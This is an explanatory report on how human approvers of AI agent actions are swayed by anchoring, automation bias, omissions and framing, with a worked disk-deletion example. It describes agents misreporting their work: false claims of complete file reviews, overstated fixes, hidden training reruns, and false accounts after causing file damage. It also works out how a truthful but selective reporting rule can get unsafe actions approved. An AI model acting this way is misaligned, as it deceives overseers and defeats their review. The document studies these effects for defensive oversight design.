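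Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. An agent that clears disk space wouldn't normally count as high-risk, and awareness may not be enough anyway. In Röseler's three replications, warning people about anchoring beforehand made no detectable difference, although a warning about automation bias might work better.

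Anchoring and automation bias can occur separately. An anchored reviewer may open the folder and read the file names but still underestimate the risk because they started from 5%, while a reviewer with automation bias never opens the folder. Many studies can't distinguish the two. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, treat anchoring as part of automation bias and use the same measure of reliance for both.

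To identify anchoring, an auditor should test whether the agent's verdict still shifts reviewers' risk estimates when they know the verdict is uninformative or wrong. For example, if reviewers know that a computer drew the stated risk at random but still give lower estimates after seeing 5% than after seeing 40%, the difference must be anchoring, because trust in the agent can't explain it. If the difference disappears when they know the number is random, they had been relying on the agent.

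Whether that reliance was excessive depends on the agent's record for that type of action. For example, an agent's "low risk" verdict may have nearly always been right for temporary files but often wrong for shared folders. If checking a shared folder takes ten seconds, accepting the verdict there as readily as for temporary files would be automation bias.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that probability theory doesn't determine how much a person should revise their judgment after an AI recommendation without some assumption about how the recommendation arises. An auditor therefore can't call a weight of 0.5 on the agent's verdict too high without knowing something about the agent's accuracy.

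In the wheel of fortune and loaded dice experiments, people were swayed by numbers they knew or could easily see were irrelevant, which is anchoring in the strict sense. But in the larger literature covered by *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, random numbers had smaller effects or none, and in the metastudy of moderators, less informative anchors had less effect. An agent would therefore probably lose much of its influence if reviewers stopped believing it. Misplaced trust seems to be a bigger problem for agent review than strict anchoring.

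### When the pull changes a decision

In the disk-space example, suppose that the reviewer looks at the folder's path and puts the risk of losing something important at 30%. They refuse any deletion with a risk of 20% or more. The agent states a risk of 5%. If the reviewer gives both numbers equal weight, the new estimate is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

This is below the threshold, so the reviewer approves the deletion and the logs are gone.

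More generally, let *I* be the reviewer's initial estimate, *A* the agent's stated risk, *T* the refusal threshold and *w* the weight of advice. When the reviewer starts above the threshold and the agent is below it, the decision changes if

*w* > (*I* − *T*) / (*I* − *A*)

Here the reviewer would approve only with a weight above (30 − 20) / (30 − 5), or 0.4. At 0.41, the pathologists' weight without time pressure, the estimate would fall to about 19.8%, just low enough to approve. At the 0.30 typical of advice from other people, it would be 22.5% and the reviewer would still refuse. A reviewer who started at 60% would approve only with a weight above about 0.73. So a reassuring verdict is mainly a risk in close decisions, where small differences in the weight can change the outcome.

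The approval may be reasonable. If the agent had examined the files and its estimates were as reliable as the reviewer's, 17.5% would be a fair compromise. But if the agent based its 5% on the folder's name, which the reviewer had already considered, averaging the two numbers counts the same clue twice. A reviewer can avoid this only if the report includes what the agent checked.

Equal weights are also a simplification. Agents often give their verdict in words, and people don't move a fixed share of the way towards a verdict given in words. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI system then gave the recommendation "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. On average, they moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest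 when it contradicted a strong belief and barely moved when it confirmed one.

A seven-point shift would take the reviewer from 30% to 23%, which is still a refusal. But the average includes many cases where the person already agreed with the AI, so reviewers whom the agent contradicts would probably move further. The result suggests that a plain "low risk" can sway even a reviewer with strong doubts.

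There is little evidence on whether these effects on estimates carry over to real approvals. The pathologists gave percentages rather than yes-or-no decisions, and the researchers applied the 25% threshold afterwards. Kovach and colleagues measured beliefs, and Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people answered a question. A reviewer who approves or refuses an action may not form a numerical estimate, in which case the agent's number may have no estimate to shift.

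### Is anchoring exploitable?

Anchoring clearly meets the replication requirement for numbers that address the question at hand, and it fails for incidental ones.

It also meets the control requirement, because the agent, or whoever influences it, chooses whether to give a risk figure, how low to set it and where to put it. A low figure may be especially effective, because more extreme anchors had larger effects in the metastudy of moderators. In the same metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so moving the verdict to an earlier screen is unlikely to weaken the anchoring.

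The order in which people see information may matter more. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) gave 289 people an anchor either before or after background information and found stronger anchoring when the anchor came first. They report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but their averages imply about 0.79, so only the direction of the effect deserves any confidence. That direction supports having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the agent's verdict.

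Evidence from related settings suggests that AI advice can move estimates far enough to change close decisions, but no study described here measures how much an agent's verdict lowers the rate at which approvers catch its bad actions. It would be reasonable to take simple precautions against anchoring now and measure its effect before adopting more demanding ones.

### What anchoring would look like in review records

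To test for anchoring, an auditor has to compare requests that carry the same real risk but received different verdicts from the agent. Reviewers will refuse fewer of the requests that the agent calls low-risk, but this alone isn't evidence of anchoring, because it would also happen if the agent were accurate and the reviewers were sensible. Existing records may contain useful pairs, since agents describe similar actions differently from one session to the next. For example, two requests to delete the same kind of folder might be marked "5% risk" and "15% risk".

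If anchoring is at work, reviewers' estimates should follow the stated number even when they have opened the folder and seen the same files. Their refusals should follow it too, at least in close cases. Both effects should persist after reviewers learn that the agent's numbers have been unreliable. If automation bias is at work instead, reviewers should open fewer folders when the report includes a reassuring verdict, but those who do open them should decide about equally well whatever the verdict. If reviewers trust the agent sensibly, they should rely on it less for the types of action where it has often been wrong.

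Old records can still mislead, because the agent may have stated 5% instead of 15% after seeing something the record doesn't show. Assigning the numbers at random avoids this problem. An auditor could take harmless copies of past requests, attach a stated risk of 5% or 40%, and ask reviewers for their own estimate as well as a decision. The auditor would tell half the reviewers that the number is random and let the other half believe, until the test is over, that it came from the agent.

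Suppose that reviewers who believe the number is the agent's give an average estimate of 18% after seeing 5% and 32% after seeing 40%. Their anchoring index is (32 − 18) / (40 − 5), or 0.40. If reviewers who know the number is random give averages of 26% and 30%, their index is 0.11. Anchoring would then explain a little over a quarter of the number's effect on the first group, and trust in the agent would explain the rest. The auditor should also compare refusals.

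Such results describe the review process rather than individual reviewers. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that susceptibility to anchoring can't be measured reliably. Someone who follows the anchor on one question won't necessarily follow it on the next. An auditor who used a few anchored decisions to pick the most resistant reviewers would mostly be picking by chance.

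## Judging what a report leaves out

A report can mislead even if it gives no verdict and states nothing false. In the disk-space example, the agent could truthfully write that the folder takes up 40 gigabytes, that it contains compiler output and that the next build will recreate that output. The reviewer would still not know about the customer logs. This is selective presentation, which means showing some relevant facts and leaving out, burying or reframing others.

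### Why hiding bad news shouldn't work

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which hiding bad news fails. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) says that in these models the person with the information must tell the truth, but not necessarily the whole truth.

Suppose an agent runs a safety check before every deletion. The check gives a score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and all five scores are equally common. The agent can show or withhold the score but can't change it. Its goal is to make the deletion seem as safe as possible to the reviewer.

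If the agent withheld every score, the reviewer would assume the average, which is 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing it. Once agents always show those scores, a missing score must be a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an agent with a 3 does better by showing it too. A missing score must now be a 1 or a 2, so an agent with a 2 also does better by showing it. That leaves only the 1, so the reviewer knows that a missing score is a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

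The argument holds only if the reviewer knows what the agent could have disclosed and can check what it does disclose. The reviewer must also know that the agent is trying to get approval, and must follow the reasoning to the end.

A reviewer often doesn't know what an agent could have disclosed, because the agent may never have looked. Suppose an agent asks to delete 1,000 folders, 10% of which contain something valuable. It opens half of them before asking, includes the file listing if it finds nothing valuable, and omits it otherwise. The reviewer then receives 550 requests without a listing. The agent never opened 500 of those folders, and 50 of the 500 contain something valuable. It opened the other 50, found something valuable, and withheld the listing. So 100 of the 550 requests, or 18%, would delete something valuable. If the agent had opened every folder, all the requests without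 a listing would.

A reviewer who refuses deletions with a risk of 20% or more would approve one at 18% without misreading the report's omission. A missing listing would be much more informative if the agent had to record whether it opened the folder and the log confirmed its answer.

### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

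Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. This wasn't because they doubted that there was anything to disclose, since they knew the sender had a number. Their guesses also fitted their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what a sender's silence meant. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

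Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when they had no repeated feedback. Reviewers of agent actions are often in the same position, since someone who approves the deletion may hear about the missing logs weeks later or not at all. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### Gaps that readers don't notice

The receivers in that game could at least see that the sender had withheld something, but readers of a longer report may not notice a gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with a fault tree, a chart that groups the ways a system can fail into branches. The chart showed reasons why a car might fail to start. Some students saw six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a category for all other problems. Others saw the same chart with three of those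 six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

If readers had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned those branches' share to the "other" category. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those from a repeat with professional mechanics.

| Readers of the shortened chart | Branches removed | "Other" on the full chart | "Other" on the shortened chart | "Other" if readers had fully allowed for the gap |
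|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gap as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same chart. Only 29 mechanics took part in total, so the difference is uncertain, but expertise may well help without solving the problem.

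A second study by the same team replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened chart judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. If reviewers respond the same way, a short list of risks could hide the risk the agent left out and also make a deletion look safer overall.

Two other explanations are more innocent. Readers may reasonably assume that whoever drew the chart included the main causes, or they may put a cause from a missing branch into one that remains, for example by counting a fault in the starter's wiring as a battery problem. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations against a third, that people rely on the causes that come to mind easily. They again found that people assigned too little probability to "other", and concluded that this reliance is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Uncertainty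 about which category a cause belonged to made the problem worse in some cases.

In the disk-space example, the agent might list three risks: a program may be using the files, the deletion may fail for lack of permission, and the next build may take longer. A reviewer could weigh all three correctly and never ask whether the folder contains the only copy of something.

### When readers know they have heard one side

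Telling people that something is missing doesn't remove the bias. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave students short summaries of legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. Some of the students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers repeatedly told them so.

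In the first experiment, with 137 students and six cases, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average. Those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5, and those who read both sides predicted 11.3. A third experiment used four-minute video speeches by actors playing lawyers, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes, up from 2.8 in the first. In both experiments, the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of ten votes, so one-sided arguments could change which side a reader expected to win.

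Everyone read a background summary that included all the facts used in the arguments. Students who saw one side lacked only the other side's case, which Brenner and colleagues had deliberately made easy to predict, so the result is good evidence of a bias rather than a lack of information.

Students who saw one side were also slightly more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who saw both sides. The difference is small, but people who know less should give wider ranges. One-sided arguments had the largest effect when both sides had a strong case, so close decisions are again most at risk.

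Asking people one question about the missing arguments cut the bias by more than half. In the fourth experiment, half of 149 students first rated whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two one-sided groups was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. The students who were asked rated the missing side as only slightly weaker on average, so the bias seems to come mainly from not thinking about the other side rather than from a low opinion of it.

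Before approving the deletion, a reviewer could likewise consider how strong the case against it would be. This might remind them that other programs write to the same disk. However, the students knew there was an opponent and could guess the opponent's arguments, whereas an agent's request usually has no opponent. The students were also predicting other people's votes for course credit, so their results are only distant evidence about reviewers.

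*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a preregistered study with 1,261 people. According to the news article *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right?*, participants read about a fictional school that was short of water. One group saw only reasons to merge with another school, a second saw only reasons to stay separate, and a third saw both. People who had about half of the information thought it was about as adequate as the fully informed group thought theirs was, and their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read. Because the school was invented, participants had little prior knowledge to draw on. The Psychologist suggests that future research could test people who already know a fair amount about the topic, as many reviewers do.

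A little information may also discourage people from looking for more. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) reports that a short medical briefing made people substantially overconfident and affected their later decisions. In one experiment, people given a short briefing diagnosed less accurately than those given none or a longer one. In a second experiment, where people could choose when to stop gathering information, accuracy didn't differ significantly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect on confidence than for the harm to accuracy.

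### Wording and order

Framing changes the wording but not the facts. "Frees 40 gigabytes" and "permanently destroys 40 gigabytes of files" describe the same deletion. The Many Labs project, which replicated anchoring, also retested the best-known framing problem, in which people choose between two responses to a disease outbreak. Describing the outcomes as lives saved instead of deaths again changed people's choices, though the effect was about half as large as in the original study. People make a choice in this problem instead of giving a rating, so it is closer to an approval decision than many bias experiments are.

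How a report divides a topic can matter too. In the car study, splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important, while adding detail to the chart had only small effects. An agent that lists three overlapping benefits and one broad risk might similarly make the benefits seem more important.

Auditors can also introduce framing effects through the way they word their questions. Slovic and colleagues report a comparison of four ways to ask how deadly various conditions are. When people estimated the death rate from heart attacks directly, their answers averaged 13,011 deaths per 100,000 people affected. When they estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, their answers implied only 131. The actual figure was 16,250. An auditor who compares reviewers' risk estimates should therefore ask the question in the same form every time.

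The order of ordinary facts is less of a concern. In the first experiment by Brenner and colleagues, the order of the two sides' arguments made no reliable difference for students who read both, but that group had only 34 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. There is better evidence that an early anchor has more influence than a late one, so a defender should address the position of the agent's verdict first and the order of the facts second.

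### How a truthful report can steer an unbiased reviewer

Whoever chooses the information a reviewer receives can influence the decision even if the reviewer has none of these biases. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The investigation that produces the most convictions does so in 60% of cases, even though the judge understands that the prosecutor designed it for that purpose.

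The same reasoning applies to approving an agent's actions. Suppose 90% of actions are safe, and the reviewer approves only when at least 95% sure that an action is safe. Without any information the reviewer is 90% sure and refuses everything. The agent's best reporting rule labels every safe action "clear". It also labels a share *q* of the unsafe actions "clear" and the rest "unsafe". When the reviewer sees "clear", the probability that the action is safe is

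0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × *q*)

This must be at least 0.95, so *q* can't exceed 0.045 / 0.095, or about 47%. The agent then wins approval for all the safe actions and 47% of the unsafe ones:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.474 = 94.7%

The reviewer can approve at most 94.7% of actions (0.90 / 0.95) under any rule, because at least 95% of approved actions must be safe and only 90% of all actions are safe.

| Reporting rule | Safe actions approved, of 900 | Unsafe actions approved, of 100 | Share of all actions approved |
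|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Full disclosure | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Best rule for winning approval | 900 | 47 | 94.7% |

The rule raises the agent's approval rate by less than five percentage points, but it removes all the benefit the reviewer gets from having a report. Someone who requires 95% confidence is treating the harm from one bad approval as 19 times the benefit of a good one. The 47 bad approvals therefore cancel out the benefit of the 900 good ones, and the reviewer does no better on average than by refusing everything.

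In practice, such a rule could be a shallow check. A check that looks only at the names of a folder's main subfolders might pass every safe folder and about half the unsafe ones. This could happen even if the agent reports each result truthfully and nobody chose the check to mislead.

If 99% of actions are safe, the same reviewer will approve an action without any information about it. The agent then does best by revealing nothing, which gets every unsafe action approved. When unsafe actions are rare, an agent that wants approval may therefore not need a clever reporting rule.

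### What the commitment assumption requires

The 94.7% figure assumes that the agent commits to a rule before it knows whether the action is safe, that it then follows the rule, and that the reviewer knows the rule. Without this commitment, an agent that found the customer logs would always prefer to write "clear", and a reviewer who understood this would ignore the word.

Fréchette's (2017) laboratory design varies the degree of commitment. A sender chooses a reporting plan, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and can secretly revise the plan. The message the receiver gets follows the original plan with a set probability and the revised plan otherwise. The Grossman and Milgrom models have checkable statements and no commitment, while the prosecutor example has full commitment.

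Partial commitment to a reporting rule can be enough to sway a reviewer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose report sometimes follows an official rule and sometimes contains whatever the country's leader wants, without the reader knowing which. In the deletion example, an agent in the same position could make its official rule stricter to compensate for the reports that ignore it, and still win approval for 94.7% of actions as long as at least 53% of its reports followed the rule. Below that point, "clear" would be less than 95% reliable even if the rule flagged every unsafe action, so an unbiased reviewer would refuse everything.

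Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 94.7% is an upper limit for an unbiased reviewer with these beliefs. They add that the sender may be able to conceal the result of an investigation without changing the outcome, if the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reveals. The receiver then treats a missing result from a known check as bad news, as in the 1981 models.

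A fixed check or report template applies the same rule to thousands of requests, so software can come close to commitment even if the agent promises nothing. The other part of the assumption, that reviewers know the rule, is less realistic. Few people who see "checks passed" could say what share of unsafe deletions would pass the same checks, and if they guess too low, more than 47% could get through.

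### Separating bias from control over information

The worked example shows how much a warning could achieve. A reviewer who takes every "clear" at face value would approve all 100 unsafe actions from an agent that always wrote "clear". An unbiased reviewer who knew the agent's rule would approve at most 47. If the agent disclosed everything, the reviewer would approve none. In this example, bias accounts for up to 53 of the bad approvals, and the agent's control over information accounts for the other 47.

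Warning reviewers that reports may be selective can prevent at most 53 of the errors. The other 47 would remain because those reviewers already know the report is selective and draw the right conclusion from it. Warned reviewers can demand more certainty, but if they required 99%, they would refuse every action, safe or not, unless the reporting rule became more accurate. To prevent the remaining errors without refusing safe actions, reviewers need evidence that the agent didn't choose.

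Even the figure of 53 is optimistic, because students in the experiments on one-sided evidence still favoured the side they had read despite repeated warnings. The question about the missing arguments worked better than the warnings, probably because it gave them something specific to think about.

Neglect of missing information is a serious candidate for exploitation under the three-part test. Several teams have found it with different tasks, although most of the later studies varied the original designs instead of repeating them exactly. The agent directly controls the trigger because it decides whether to mention the customer logs and which risks to list. Framing also meets the replication and control criteria, but there is too little evidence that the order of ordinary facts affects approval to justify a separate safeguard.

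The size of the effect on approvals is less certain. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer bad requests when they saw fuller information, which is direct evidence that omissions affect approvals. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra approvals under the ordinary prompt came from reviewers who overlooked the missing information and how many came from reviewers who noticed it was missing and guessed reasonably.

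An auditor could separate the effect of lacking a fact from the effect of not noticing that it's missing by showing three groups of reviewers different versions of the disk-space request. The first version lists the customer logs, the second says "Folder contents: not listed", and the third doesn't mention the contents. Suppose 80% of reviewers refuse the first version or ask for more information, compared with 50% for the second and 20% for the third. The drop from 80% to 50% measures the effect of lacking the fact when the gap is obvious, and the drop from 50% to 20% measures the effect of not noticing the gap. If the second and third groups had instead given about the same result, pointing out the gap would make little difference, and the company should focus on showing reviewers the file listing.

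## Reviewing an agent's summaries and logs

A reviewer who doesn't trust the agent's choice of facts can read the log. In the disk-space example, it would show whether the agent ever opened the folder. But a log can run to hundreds of steps, so most people start with a summary, which is again the agent's own account. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, notes that users can verify a summary only by going back to what the agent did, and that detailed logs can overwhelm anyone who isn't a developer.

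### What people miss with the full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a log of its actions with screenshots and short summaries.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium. Participants could change the plan or try again, so these figures reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent, not how often people caught the agent's errors.

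In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A log can therefore also mislead if it records the agent's own account of its actions instead of what happened. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

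Nine of the 12 participants found the log too long, repetitive or hard to relate to anything meaningful. Some carried on despite their doubts. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter designs

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary and asked people whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The Flowchart design drew the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The Citation design explained the answer in prose, with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available next to the summary.

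| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The best and worst designs differ by only six judgements. Each design had its own questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually hard question could account for much of the gap. People using the Specification design also took longest and consulted the full log most often, which may have helped them as much as the design did.

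The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and deliberately matched them to the agent's log, even where the log was wrong. If the agent logged that it had met a requirement, the summary showed a tick. An agent that mistook the customer logs for compiler output could produce a similar checklist, with a tick beside "contains only build files".

### Faster checking with the same catch rate

The third study tested a new interface on 12 new people. The interface linked each requirement and assumption to the matching log entries and screenshots, and marked requirements with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Each person judged four answers with the original log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

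Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = correction × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

The correction slightly shrinks the effect size, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For example, when people missed an error, they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the original log and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the combined standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to about 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

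| Measure | Original log | New interface | *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, up from 35 with the original log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers. The new interface may have saved some time and prevented some false alarms, but people caught no more errors with it.

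Samples this small can't rule out a real benefit. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the true catch rate with the new interface could be up to about 28 percentage points higher or lower than with the old one. A study that tests 12 people under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two results. The time saved on caught errors is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

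The rise in misplaced confidence has slightly better support, but its interval only just excludes zero. It rests on 11 missed errors per interface and is one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. It is consistent with the misplaced confidence reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. An auditor choosing between two summary designs should therefore compare catch rates rather than reviewers' confidence.

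### When a sensible process passes for a correct result

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured simply because the summary offered evidence. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that an outline of the process can hide mistakes in carrying out individual steps.

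A sensible process is some evidence of a correct result, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose 90% of deletion requests are safe, and a sensible-looking plan accompanies 95% of the safe requests and 85% of the unsafe ones. The probability that a request with such a plan is safe is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 91%

The plan has raised it by one percentage point. In the disk-space example, the agent might plan to find the largest folders, pick out those that a build can recreate and delete them. This plan is good even if the agent later makes the mistake of picking a folder that contains customer logs.

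The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from participants' own explanations, and they gave the same reason for accepting correct answers. A proper test would present the same wrong result with a tidy account and with an untidy one, then compare how often reviewers catch the error.

Similarly, several working developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 relied on plans and also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found test results easier to review than code. Another argued that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Test results are better evidence than a plan because they record something that happened, but tests cover only what their author thought of. After the deletion, the next build would probably succeed and pass every test, because the software doesn't need last month's customer logs to run.

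Some of these developers also skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. That is reasonable if the agents checked different things, but two agents that both read the name "old build files" could easily make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody can read everything an agent does. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed by using them.

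### Watching the agent work

A reviewer can also watch the agent instead of reading about it afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings of it. They let the video run to approve the agent's actions or skipped the task to object.

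People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising, averaged over 16 dark patterns. The paper's text reports improvements for 14 of the 16, but its table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. When supervising, people avoided pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time, up from 33% alone, but they avoided pages that falsely implied users had to register only 25% of the time, down from 40%. Only about 11 people faced each dark pattern in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

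Part of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided those 11 dark patterns 98% of the time and the other five 54% of the time. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people did much worse when it left the decision to them. They still did better than people working alone, who avoided those five 33% of the time. Some people also avoided a dark pattern without noticing it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected. The study doesn't report how often people would have stopped a harmless task.

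*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison of ways to supervise AI agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them.

Supervising also seemed to narrow people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. That gap could be due to chance, and the agent's path may have contained less to notice. In the interviews, which are more informative, four people said they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and another said, "I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags but decided they might be too small after returning to the website. Similarly, a reviewer who follows the agent to the build folder might never ask whether deleting something safer would free the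 same space.

### Commands without their effects

Some bad approvals happen because the approval prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including some security flaws that had not yet caused harm. In 31 of them, a contributing cause was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

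The problem here is missing information rather than bias, because even a careful reviewer who reads every word of such a prompt can't tell which files will change. The share of 31 in 290 doesn't measure how common these prompts are, because people mostly report the cases that went wrong. In 80 reports, possibly including some of the 31, users had let the agent act without asking, so a clearer prompt would have helped only if they had switched prompts back on.

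Reviewers also can't rely on the agent to notice the damage afterwards. In the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, gave a false account in 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome of recovery was known.

### Overstated reports without an attacker

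Agents often overstate their work in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success, for example by saying that a fix worked when it didn't. The share among all false claims could be lower, because users may be especially likely to discover this kind of error when the problem comes back.

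An agent can also claim to have checked something it never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review. The prompts were neutral, the files fit within the models' limits, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs.

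| What the agent reported | Incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 (53%) |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 (28%) |
| Admitted the gap | 152 (20%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, so a reviewer would be wrong to treat such a claim as harmless. Models differed in whether they made false claims or just didn't mention that a review was incomplete. In its incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 made a false claim 59% of the time and never omitted the gap without making a false claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim 10% of the time and only omitted the gap 66% of the time. A company that checks only for false statements would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

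Errors in agents' summaries mostly favour approval. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With only 21 such reports, their true error rate could be as high as about 13%, but an agent's admission of a problem seems more reliable than its claim of success.

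Agents also write up research selectively. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better training method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. While working, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

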